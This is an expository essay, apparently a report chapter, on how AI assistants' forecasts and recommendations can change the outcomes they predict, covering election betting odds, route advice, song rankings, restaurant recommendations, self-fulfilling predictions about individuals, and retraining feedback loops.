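No study has yet measured how an AI assistant's election forecast changes votes. Researchers could run one by adding a candidate's chance of winning to the answers that randomly chosen users receive, then checking official records of who voted. Because ballots are secret, the researchers would have to ask users whom they voted for. But a trial with a few thousand users would not show what happens when a whole electorate receives the same forecast and donors and journalists also react to it. For now, studies of polls and exit polls are the closest substitute.

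### Betting odds in chatbots' answers

An assistant's forecast may come from a betting market. All the tools in IFPG's study commonly cited the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi when asked who was winning a race and what the latest polls showed. Tim Chambers, whose firm conducted the research, told NPR this was "very troubling" because people can manipulate betting markets. The practice has some merit, because AI forecasters have struggled to beat market prices on questions that many people bet on. But most election markets are much smaller than the famous ones.

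AI assistants can report a candidate's chances of winning even when the user asks only who the best candidate is. In May 2026, for *Boca de IA* (2026), ITS Rio asked seven assistants about that year's Brazilian elections, using new accounts with no history. When asked who the best candidate for president was, the AI search service Perplexity answered that there was no absolute best, but reported that Flávio Bolsonaro led in prediction markets while several polls put Lula ahead. When asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, it called Tarcísio de Freitas the "strongest name" and cited a market probability of 82.5% that he would win.

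Perplexity's table for the presidential race also put Polymarket's odds in the same column as the polls. Bolsonaro's 43.65% chance of winning appeared above his 35% share of the first-round vote in a poll, as if the two figures measured the same thing. This could cause the confusion that Westwood and colleagues found in their survey. Fortune (2026) reports that American election administrators were also worried about this confusion and were discussing how to teach the public that odds are not polls or vote counts.

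Betting odds quoted in assistants' answers could create a feedback loop. Suppose someone bets $2,000 on a little-known candidate for Congress and lifts the odds from 40% to 55%. Assistants now describe the candidate as the favourite. A trader who sees the price and then asks an assistant mistakes the answer for independent confirmation and buys, although both reflect the same bet. The odds rise to 58%, and assistants report the new figure, even though no voter has changed sides.

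There is some evidence for most of the steps. Small bets can move many of these markets, because 87% of those on the 2026 congressional races held less than $10,000, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). People who don't bet also look at the odds. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 likely voters in which 19% had browsed prediction markets without placing a bet.

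Text written by AI reaches traders as well. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is feeding users fabricated information* describes the AI-written timelines that Polymarket displays beside its markets. One entry cited the Associated Press for news about a presidential run by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had never announced one, and the link led to a page that did not exist. It is unclear whether anyone traded on such entries.

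A forecast may have moved a betting market on the night of the 2018 midterms. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood and colleagues note that the odds on PredictIt, a betting site, then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly jumped. Traders may have been following the forecast or misreading the same counts.

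Nobody has observed the whole loop. Traders can make a forecast of a share's price come true by bidding up the share, but bidding up a candidate adds no votes, and the betting market pays out on the official result. This limits the loop, because anyone with a good poll can profit by betting against inflated odds, although in a small race there may be no poll and little money to win.

The odds can therefore fulfil themselves only if they affect voters or the people who run and pay for campaigns. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raises the possibility that long odds will discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, once warned a court that they could affect fundraising, morale, voters' preferences and turnout. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political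 Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* recounts that the appeals court found too little concrete evidence for the warning at that stage, but said its view could change if market prices turned out to confuse voters about which candidates could win.

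## Route advice, product rankings and personal predictions

People ask for a route, a restaurant or a pair of shoes every day. When many of them follow the same advice, the effect depends on the forecast behind it. Advice about something scarce, such as an empty road or a free table, assumes there will be room, but each person who follows it leaves less room for others. Advice about something popular, such as a hit song or a messaging app, assumes that other people will choose it too, which becomes more likely as more people follow the advice.

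A single recommendation can be partly self-fulfilling and partly self-defeating. If an assistant tells thousands of people that a small restaurant is the town's favourite and that they won't need to book, the rush of customers helps make the first claim true and makes the second false.

### When too many drivers take the faster road

Suppose 10,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two roads. Road A takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 250 cars that use it. Road B always takes 35 minutes. With 3,000 cars on A and 7,000 on B, A takes 27 minutes, so an assistant that answers "take A" is right. The table shows the result when different numbers of drivers follow that advice.

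| Drivers who switch from B to A | Cars on A | Time on A | Time on B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 27 min | 35 min | 32.6 min |
| 20 | 3,020 | 27.1 min | 35 min | 32.6 min |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 35 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| 2,800 | 5,800 | 38.2 min | 35 min | 36.9 min |

If 20 drivers follow the advice and switch from road B to road A, they slow A by about five seconds, and the advice is still right. If 2,800 drivers switch, which is 40% of those on B, they would have done better to ignore the advice.

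The two roads take equally long when 5,000 cars use A. A forecast of 35 minutes for both is then correct, but the drivers who switched to A have gained nothing, and the 3,000 who were already there have each lost eight minutes. An accurate forecast can therefore leave drivers worse off than no forecast. The average journey is shortest, at 32.5 minutes, when only 2,500 cars use A.

Correcting the advice each day may not help. Suppose the assistant always recommends the road that was faster the day before, and 40% of the drivers on the other road switch. After the morning when A takes 38.2 minutes, it recommends B, which leaves 3,480 cars on A and cuts A's time to 28.9 minutes. It then recommends A, whose time rises to 39.4 minutes, so the advice is wrong every morning. Apps that update routes during the journey can avoid some of these swings.

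### Arthur's bar problem

The economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Every Thursday, a hundred people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know the attendance in past weeks but decide without consulting one another. Any expectation they all share turns out wrong, as at the festival whose visitors avoid any crowd they hear about. If everyone expects the bar to be crowded, for example, they all stay home and it is empty.

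In Arthur's computer simulation, each person had a few randomly chosen, simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance varied from week to week but averaged 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, even though people kept switching rules.

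In Arthur's model, attendance settled around 60 because people used different rules. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all pick the same one each week, so either all 100 people would come or none would. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer would have the same effect, however good its forecasting method was.

### What navigation apps do to traffic

Drivers followed shared advice long before language model assistants existed, and researchers have studied its effects on traffic in simulations and on real roads.

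Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated rush-hour traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They varied the share of drivers who used a navigation app from none to all in steps of 10%, while the rest chose roughly the fastest route themselves. They repeated each simulation ten times with different drivers. When everyone used an app, cars covered 12% to 14% fewer road segments in Florence, 10% to 14% fewer in Rome and 4% to 7% fewer in Milan.

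In heavy traffic, the apps cut carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit often faded as more joined. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most when 20% of drivers used it, but at high adoption it raised them by 9.1% compared with no app. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. The cities may have differed because the apps sent drivers in Rome to roads that were already busy, and drivers in Milan to roads with room for more cars.

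These simulations probably exaggerate the harm from a live app. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes from the apps for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and could not steer drivers around jams their own advice had caused. An assistant that recommends a route from general knowledge has the same weakness.

Apps can also save their users time. In a simulation of Salt Lake City, Tomkins and Tsogsuren, two Google researchers, found that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5% on average, and by 12.5% when it changed their route. They used traffic from the pandemic and expected larger savings once congestion returned. The results from Rome suggest that those larger savings would depend on how many drivers followed the app and where it sent them.

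The best direct evidence that an app's advice changes traffic comes from an experiment on real roads, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternate days for six months, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each of ten American cities, offering only alternatives that took a similar time. The change affected under 2% of trips, but speeds rose by about 2% on the congested stretches and about 0.35% across all the roads involved, including those that received the extra cars. People who didn't use the app benefited too.

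The improvement is small, and Google's own researchers reported it, but it shows that an app with a large audience can change the traffic it predicts. The result also makes it plausible that less careful advice to the same share of drivers could slow a road down. The experiment measured the effect of spreading drivers out, not how much congestion the app's ordinary advice causes.

Route advice can also harm people who never asked for directions. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, people in French towns complain that Waze sends through traffic down minor roads, sometimes when the main road is hardly congested. One objected that Waze treats streets leading to schools and hospitals like any others. A driver may save two minutes by taking a minor road, but the people who live there get a steady stream of cars.

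### Songs that become hits because they look popular

A false claim that something is popular can become true. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

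The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so any differences between worlds arose from chance and from visitors' reactions to earlier choices.

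Forecasters can rarely observe what would have happened if nobody had read their forecast, but the independent group provides that comparison. Popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Different songs did well in different worlds. Songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

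In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and the inequality between songs and the differences between worlds both increased. The second version more closely resembles a ranked list of recommendations, but it changed both the order and the layout, so we can't separate their effects.

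A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), tested false rankings on 12,207 people by inverting the real popularity order of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not come to match the inverted order.

These experiments are only a partial guide to AI recommendations. An assistant that names three songs doesn't usually say how many people have downloaded them, so its users learn less about one another than the visitors did. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it.

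The number of readers matters less here than when they arrive. Twenty early downloads can move a song up the list that every later visitor sees, whereas twenty drivers no longer affect traffic once they have gone home. If nobody could see those downloads, they would barely affect the song's success.

### Whether people follow an assistant's recommendations

A recommendation can concentrate demand only if people act on it. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked volunteers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their web browsing. The study looked at people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, and compared the week after the recommendation with earlier weeks.

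The share who searched for the brand on Google rose from 2.9% to 7.2%, and the share who visited one of its product pages at a retailer rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for similar brands that the assistant had not named rose by only 0.6 percentage points. When an assistant mentioned a brand without recommending it, searches rose by 1.8 points.

These figures are observational, so some people may have become interested in a brand during the conversation for other reasons. The researchers could not see purchases, and both work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of analysis. But the comparison with brands that were not named is a good sign that the recommendation matters. If the estimate is right, a million recommendations produce 43,000 extra searches.

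### Whether AI recommendations concentrate demand

Some brands appear in assistants' answers very consistently. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* put its questions about 50 brands in five industries to three AI systems in February 2026 and again in September. The brands' shares of recommendations in the two months had a correlation of 0.994. In February, at least one of the brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers to 204 of the 250 questions. But concentration was only moderate, because answers usually named several brands and 55 of the questions already mentioned one. (The author has ties to Rankfor.AI, a company in this field.)

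The study used the same model versions both times, so the stability it found may not hold after an upgrade. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites research by Allouah and colleagues, who found that AI shopping agents can concentrate demand on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. A seller could therefore lose customers suddenly after an update, even if its product stayed the same.

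When recommending places, AI assistants leave out most of the options but don't send everyone to the same one. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali, then asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity for recommendations for eight kinds of customer. Over seven days and 2,208 answers, the assistants never recommended 85.6% of these places, but the most recommended place received only 1.9% of all recommendations.

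The answers contained 12,439 recommendations and other mentions, so names drawn at random would have missed only about 7% of the places. Some omissions make sense, since few bars suit a family with children. But a place's star rating had no clear effect on whether it appeared, while having more reviews, a website and published prices did. Ratings affected only which of the recommended places came first. Norly, a company with a commercial interest in the subject, funded and conducted the study.

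*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) reports a much larger test in five American cities, with nearly a million requests to five models. In one part, the researchers gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants near a neighbourhood and asked it to pick ten for each of 320 imaginary customers. On average, each model never picked 41.5% of the restaurants. All five left out the same 18.8%, whereas that overlap would have been 2% if their omissions had been unrelated. Many of the restaurants left out by one assistant would therefore benefit little if users switched to another. The researchers had minimised the models' random variation, so some of these restaurants might appear in ordinary answers.

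AI recommendations that leave out many restaurants may still favour some independents over big companies. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a tenth of restaurant visits followed the models' recommendations instead of present habits. The average independent restaurant would gain about $14,300 a year, while the average McDonald's would lose about $42,400. They didn't measure where people ate, but the calculation suggests that AI advice could move customers from large chains to a fairly narrow group of independent restaurants.

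The effect also depends on what people would have used otherwise. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models often favour popular items less than older recommendation systems do, although they can also amplify popularity bias. A traveller who would have picked the first result on a review site might see more variety by asking an assistant instead.

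Tourist attractions are a more worrying case because they can't expand to meet demand. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) argues that models may worsen overcrowding because they learn from web pages that mention famous sights too often, but it offers no measurements. Pitenin cites a study by Spennemann in which a model kept naming about five of Germany's roughly 2,000 Christmas markets. If a million visitors followed such a list, the markets would stay famous, but a prediction of a pleasant evening there might turn out to be wrong.

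None of these studies covers employers. Advice about where to apply for a job would probably behave like route advice, because vacancies are limited. If a firm has 10 posts and 100 applicants, their average chance of being hired is 10%. If an assistant's recommendation attracts another 900, the average chance falls to 1%, even though the firm is as good an employer as before.

### Pages written to win recommendations

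The more people an assistant's answer reaches, the more sellers gain by changing it, so they have a reason to write for assistants as well as customers. Pitenin reviews several experiments on this practice, which the trade calls generative engine optimisation. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding citations, statistics and an authoritative tone could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%. A later survey by Martinez concluded that this figure holds only if the assistant has already retrieved the page. Kumar and Lakkaraju used specially constructed text to push a rarely recommended product to the top of a model's list.

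The advice to write this way can also defeat itself. *Incumbent Advantage* found that models always chose well-known brands when products looked identical, but this advantage vanished once the products differed in quality. Claims of endorsement by an authority could also overcome it, and helped a product about as much as an extra 0.17 points on its customer rating. When a single brand used such claims, its payoff was 0.802 on the paper's scale. When every brand used them, the payoff fell to 0.007, but a brand that refused while the others used them received no recommendations. Each seller therefore has to use the claims, even though hardly any sellers gain once they all do.

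Users may lose as well, because the text that wins a recommendation is weak evidence of which product is better. Chen and colleagues warn that visibility in AI answers may come to favour businesses that can afford to invest in it. Political campaigns could rewrite their pages in the same way, and reaching undecided voters might be worth more to a campaign than a few sales are to a business. But these experiments tested products and web pages, not candidates, so they don't show how well this would work in politics.

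### Predictions about the reader

A prediction about one person's choice needs no crowd to change the outcome, because that person decides it alone.

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it. They ran four online studies with 1,305 participants. In the first two, each participant faced two boxes. Box A held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B.

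The researchers told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and was empty otherwise. Participants didn't know the prediction, and they knew that nothing they did could change what was in the box. For the other participants, a random device decided whether Box B held the $3.

Philosophers have argued about this choice, known as Newcomb's paradox, for more than half a century. Taking both boxes always pays $1 more, because the contents are already fixed. But people who believe the AI can foresee their choice may expect to find $3 only if they leave Box A behind.

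In the first study, which had 200 participants, 41% of those facing the AI gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26% of those facing the random device. In the second, which had 601, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15.3% for the random device. Some participants first chatted with an AI that asked about their habits and then hinted that it knew what they would do, but this made no difference.

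Across the two studies, about 43% of participants facing the AI gave up the dollar. If the AI always predicts that people will take one box, taking both pays $4, and these choices reduce average earnings across all participants by 10.7%. If it always predicts that they will take both, taking both pays only $1, and the loss is 42.9%.

The third study gave 303 people stories involving similar choices. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they will interview elsewhere, and they must decide whether to accept another firm's invitation to interview. Across three such stories, people gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 36.6% when a human expert had, so the effect is not specific to AI.

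In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI made the same prediction in every round, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants it predicted would take both boxes increasingly did so. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that Box B was empty every time for these participants, so they learned to take the dollar, though 30.6% of them still left it behind in the last round.

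The main limitation is that the researchers had fixed the "predictions" in advance, with no AI making them. They also told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy. The stakes were a few dollars, and the job offers were imaginary. Participants never saw a prediction before choosing, so the first three studies measure the effect of knowing that a prediction exists. An assistant that tells a user "you will probably drop out of this course" might have a different effect, such as provoking the user to prove it wrong.

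*Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017) describes an experiment in which 40 participants played 180 rounds of a game, earning money by inflating a balloon without bursting it. Forecasts that the odds might soon improve or worsen changed how much risk participants took and how much they earned, although the odds did not systematically change. The sample was small, but each participant played alone, so nobody was reacting to a crowd.

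A million readers would increase the number of people affected but not the effect on each of them. If a discouraging prediction makes each student who reads it 2 percentage points more likely to drop out, it would cause less than one extra dropout on average among twenty readers and 20,000 among a million. Each of those students might have reacted the same way if nobody else had asked. Researchers could therefore measure the effect in a trial with a few thousand students, which they couldn't do for a forecast that a whole electorate reads.

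## What happens when models learn from outcomes their answers influenced

Developers retrain their models as new data arrive, and some of those data record what people did after reading an earlier model's answers. If a discouraging prediction leads a student to drop out, the next training set contains one more example of a similar student dropping out. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this loop mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which founded the field of the same name.

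They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a developer releases model θ, people respond to it, and the resulting data follow a distribution D(θ). Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is in use. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on the data that it helped to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

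Here z is a single case, such as a student's record and whether the student graduated, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that case. Because θ affects both the penalty and the data, there are two ways to lower the risk, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the data as they are, while steering means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

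### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce.

A variant of a coin-toss example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows the difference. At a theatre festival, 70% of comedies and 30% of dramas sell out if audiences hear only an uninformative forecast of 50%. For each percentage point a forecast moves away from 50%, the actual chance of selling out moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The table gives the results for comedies. The results for dramas mirror these, with the same penalties.

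| Model | Forecast for comedies | Comedies that sell out | Average squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, but the optimal model gets a better score by exaggerating.

A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use, training the best possible model on those data, and seeing whether the new model beats the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them. Optimality is harder to check, because data produced under one model generally don't show how people would have responded to another.

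### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best parameters, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the theatre example, each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap, so the forecasts for comedies go from 70% to 74% to 74.8%. If any one of the proof's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

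Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital software that predicts which patients will soon have to return. The hospital gives those at high risk extra care after they leave, which can distort the data the model later learns from. Suppose 40% of a certain group would return without the extra care and 15% would return with it. A model retrained on the 15% figure rates the group as low-risk, the hospital stops the extra care, and the rate goes back to 40%. The next model restores the warning, and the cycle starts again. With a record of which patients received the extra care, the developer could break the cycle.

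Retraining can also settle when a model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that each outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. If s is that part and k is the reaction slope, the time people spend watching is

s + k × predicted watch time

because the platform displays a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. With k = 1.5, ordinary retraining never settles. But developers often add a penalty δ that shrinks large predictions, and retraining then settles whenever k lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction for every video ends at 2s. The figure is wrong, but the ranking of the videos follows their quality. In Hardt's illustration, even if display accounts for 90% of clicks and quality for 10%, repeated training eventually settles on quality.

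That conclusion assumes the influence is equally strong for every video. Hardt's formulas also cover unequal influence, which can rank a worse video above a better one. With δ = 1, a video with s = 5 and k = 0.5 ends with a prediction of 3.3, while one with s = 4 and k = 1.5 ends with 8. AI recommendations probably have unequal influence too, since a mention can do more for an unknown restaurant than for a famous one.

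These are mathematical results about idealised training with unlimited data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further by guaranteeing stability without any assumption about how people respond. But stability means only that a model fits the data its own predictions help produce, so a model can be stable even if its predictions help cause a bank run.

### From one answer to the next

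An assistant's feedback loop passes through many people and institutions. Suppose thousands of people ask which town in their region is about to become popular with young families, and the assistant usually names Ashby. A few hundred of them buy houses there, and prices rise by 8%. Local newspapers report a boom, and property websites add Ashby to their lists of rising towns. Within days, the assistant's search tool finds these pages, and its answers cite the price rise as evidence. Months later, the developer trains a new model on the same articles, and that model names Ashby even without searching.

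There is evidence for some of these steps. People searched more for brands after an assistant recommended them, and media coverage strongly influenced which shares chatbots picked. But nobody has tracked an answer through every step, from influencing an outcome to a model learning from that outcome.

Models could also deteriorate as they train on text that earlier models wrote, but Hardt's analysis suggests that a small share of good text can counter this. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% from a fixed source of good text, a tenth of the remaining error disappears each round, and about a third of the original error is left after ten rounds. The error fades more slowly if developers also keep all the older generated text.

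The reassurance applies only if the good text is independent of the model. The articles about Ashby are not independent, because they report what buyers did and the assistant influenced those buyers. The articles are accurate and were written by people, so a filter that removed machine-written text would leave them, and the assistant's influence, in the data.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) models several predictors that all retrain at once on data they have jointly influenced. Suppose three assistants forecast Ashby's house prices, and each percentage point added to any one forecast raises the actual figure by 0.4 points. If only one assistant retrained, its forecasts would settle. But if all three retrain together, adding one point to every forecast raises the outcome by 1.2 points, so the forecasts keep growing. Each developer could measure its own assistant's influence and correctly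 find it too weak to cause this on its own.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move people through its predictions. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the firm took action f, such as releasing a new model. The firm's performative power is

P = largest value, over all available actions f, of the average over people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

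where dist measures how different the two behaviours are. Nobody needs to define the firm's market or know its aims to estimate P, which makes it attractive to competition regulators.

The average depends on which people it includes. If a firm can change its users' daily viewing by 10 minutes, its power over those users is 10 minutes. Its power over the whole population is 0.1 minutes if its users make up 1% of the population, and 5 minutes if they make up half. The measure also adds up changes in opposite directions rather than canceling them out, so a forecast that moves equal numbers of voters to each side counts as having considerable power even though it doesn't change the election result.

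If a firm's predictions barely change people's behavior, it can do no better than learn from the data it has. A firm with more of this influence, called performative power, can also gain by steering that behavior.

Hardt and colleagues analysed competition in a theoretical model where people change their behaviour to get a better prediction, as applicants might to improve a credit score. A monopoly has the most power over people's behaviour, because they will accept any burden smaller than the value they get from the service. Personalised decisions increase that power, and alternatives to the service reduce it. Two firms offering interchangeable services can reduce it to zero.

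I doubt that competition protects an assistant's users as well as it protects the applicants in the model. Those applicants know how burdensome a firm's demands are and leave if a rival asks for less, but people who read a forecast usually can't tell that it is influencing them. And if rival assistants give correlated answers, together they may influence a great many people even if each firm has little power alone.

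In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how real users respond when search results are reordered. They built a browser extension that rearranged results at random, imitating a change to the search algorithm, and analysed tens of thousands of clicks. The same design could test an assistant by changing the order of its recommendations. However, it measures only users' immediate response, not how their clicks affect the next round of training.

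### Telling foresight from influence

Retraining tends to produce forecasts that come true, so a good track record is weak evidence of foresight. Suppose three services each give certain concerts an 80% chance of selling out and publish their forecasts in a randomly chosen half of the towns.

| Service | Forecast | Sold out where people saw the forecast | Sold out where they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
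| A | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Models A and C could both predict which concerts would sell out without a forecast, but B could not. A and B still have identical public records, and C looks like the worst of the three because when it predicted a sellout, its readers assumed they wouldn't get a ticket and stayed at home.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) formalises this comparison as a deployment effect, the difference between outcomes with and without a model in use. The paper distinguishes this from the retraining effect, the difference in outcomes when a new version replaces the previous one. A stable model has a retraining effect of about zero, even if its deployment effect is large. A developer who watches only for changes between versions could therefore wrongly conclude that a highly influential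 model has no influence.

Hardt's formula offers another test, which doesn't require hiding anything. Suppose a platform retrains without any penalty, and its predicted watch time for a video is 10 minutes, then 14, then 16. The second increase is half the first, so k = 0.5 and s = 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9 minutes. The prediction will settle at 18 minutes and be exactly right, although half of those minutes come from the prediction. The test fails if people's tastes or reactions change between rounds, as they usually do with news, and it can't be used once the predictions have stopped changing.

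A developer's own users can mislead it as well. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model can generalise from existing users to everyone else when both groups react to it. In the worst case, the users make its predictions come true while the wider population makes them false. In Ashby, buyers who took the assistant's advice might report that the town is full of young families, while rising prices drive out the families who never asked it. They also show that the more a model changes its data, the less it can learn from them. They illustrate these limits with German records from 1975 to 2017 on unemployed people and job training, not with a live trial.

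### How accurate predictions could make opinions more alike

Predictions can also change what people think. In the theoretical study *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026) combined performative prediction with a standard model of how friends influence one another.

Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1. A platform predicts everyone's current opinion and shows them matching content, so each person starts the round with

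(1 − w) × innate opinion + w × platform's prediction

where w is the person's susceptibility to the platform. People then talk to their friends, and each repeatedly averages the friends' opinions with their own starting point. The platform observes the result and uses it as the next round's prediction.

For example, two friends might have innate opinions of 0 and 1 and give each other's views the same weight as their own starting point. Without the platform, they end at 0.33 and 0.67. With it, they end at 0.40 and 0.60 if w is 0.5, and at about 0.48 and 0.52 if w is 0.9. The platform favours neither side and predicts both opinions perfectly, but its predictions carry each round's compromise into the next, so the innate opinions count for less and less. Wu and colleagues proved that, as w approaches 1, everyone in a connected network reaches the same opinion, as long as each person gives some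 weight to friends and some to their own starting point.

The platform can also connect people who have never met. If it can't observe someone, it may predict that they hold the average opinion of the people it can observe. That person then drifts towards the average, even if they ignore all their friends. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) compares this to online shopping, where a shop recommends a laptop to one customer because a stranger who browsed the same products bought it.

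Wu and colleagues simulated the process on two real networks, using real people's opinions only as the starting point. One network consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, and the other of 2,163 members of the social network Pokec whose profiles described their attitudes to smoking. When w was 1, differences of opinion almost disappeared within 50 rounds under all four prediction methods.

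Full agreement requires people to abandon their innate opinions entirely, which seems unlikely for politics or religion. The model also assumes that people always move towards a prediction. It fits a video feed better than an assistant, which seldom gets data on its users' opinions a week later. An assistant that remembers past conversations and tailors its answers to them would fit the model more closely.

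### Accurate forecasts that discourage cooperation

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, studied a game in which people must contribute to prevent a disaster. Everyone risks losing their money unless enough people contribute, in which case even those who gave nothing are safe. A selfish player therefore contributes only when exactly one more contribution is needed.

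Suppose ten people can prevent a disaster if at least five of them contribute, and everyone fully trusts a forecast of who will contribute. If the forecast names seven people, nobody's contribution seems necessary, so nobody contributes. The forecaster retrains on this result and predicts no contributions. One person alone can't prevent the disaster, so again nobody contributes, and this time the forecast is correct.

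If the first forecast names four people, each of the other six thinks theirs is the missing contribution, so all six contribute. The next forecast names those six, so everyone expects the others to contribute enough, and nobody contributes. Only a first forecast that names exactly five people keeps the group safe. It is also perfectly accurate, but a forecaster that retrains for accuracy is very unlikely to find it. Góis and colleagues proved that, for a broad range of random first forecasts, the chance of ending with no contributions approaches 100% as the group grows.

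When trust depends on past accuracy, each player gives more weight to the forecast or to their own expectations, depending on which better explained what their neighbours did. In simulations with 20 players, forecasters trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the required share of contributors was as low as 20% or 30%. Forecasters trained to protect the players produced more cooperation but made less accurate forecasts.

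In one small network, a forecaster could get everyone to contribute only by misstating what one player would do. Each misstatement lowered players' trust in the forecaster, which it later had to rebuild. A forecaster that predicted that no one would contribute was always right, and players' trust in it rose towards 100%. Góis and colleagues reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical, but point out that choosing between several accurate forecasts is not neutral.

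All of these results come from theory and simulation. Real people also contribute out of habit, a sense of fairness or fear of what others will think, so a forecast of widespread refusal might discourage them less than these results suggest. It might even shame some into contributing.

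## Limits that developers and governments place on election and financial answers

Developers can train assistants to decline certain questions, and governments can forbid assistants to answer them. In 2026 both did so for some election questions, mainly to prevent errors and favouritism. Public discussion often treats five kinds of answer as one, although they need different rules.

| Kind of answer | Typical question | How readers' reactions could change what the answer describes |
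|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | Where do I vote? | They can't |
| Live results | Who is ahead in the count? | Only if some people can still vote |
| Voting advice | Who should I vote for? | By making a tactical vote more or less useful |
| Forecast of the winner | Who will win? | By changing turnout, votes, donations and campaigning |
| Market forecast or investment advice | Will this share rise? | By moving the price |

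A wrong polling address can keep somebody from voting, but the electoral office has the right one, so an assistant can link to the office's website. A developer that doesn't want its assistant to forecast the winner has no official answer to send people to, because nobody knows for certain who will win.

### From sending voters elsewhere to answering them

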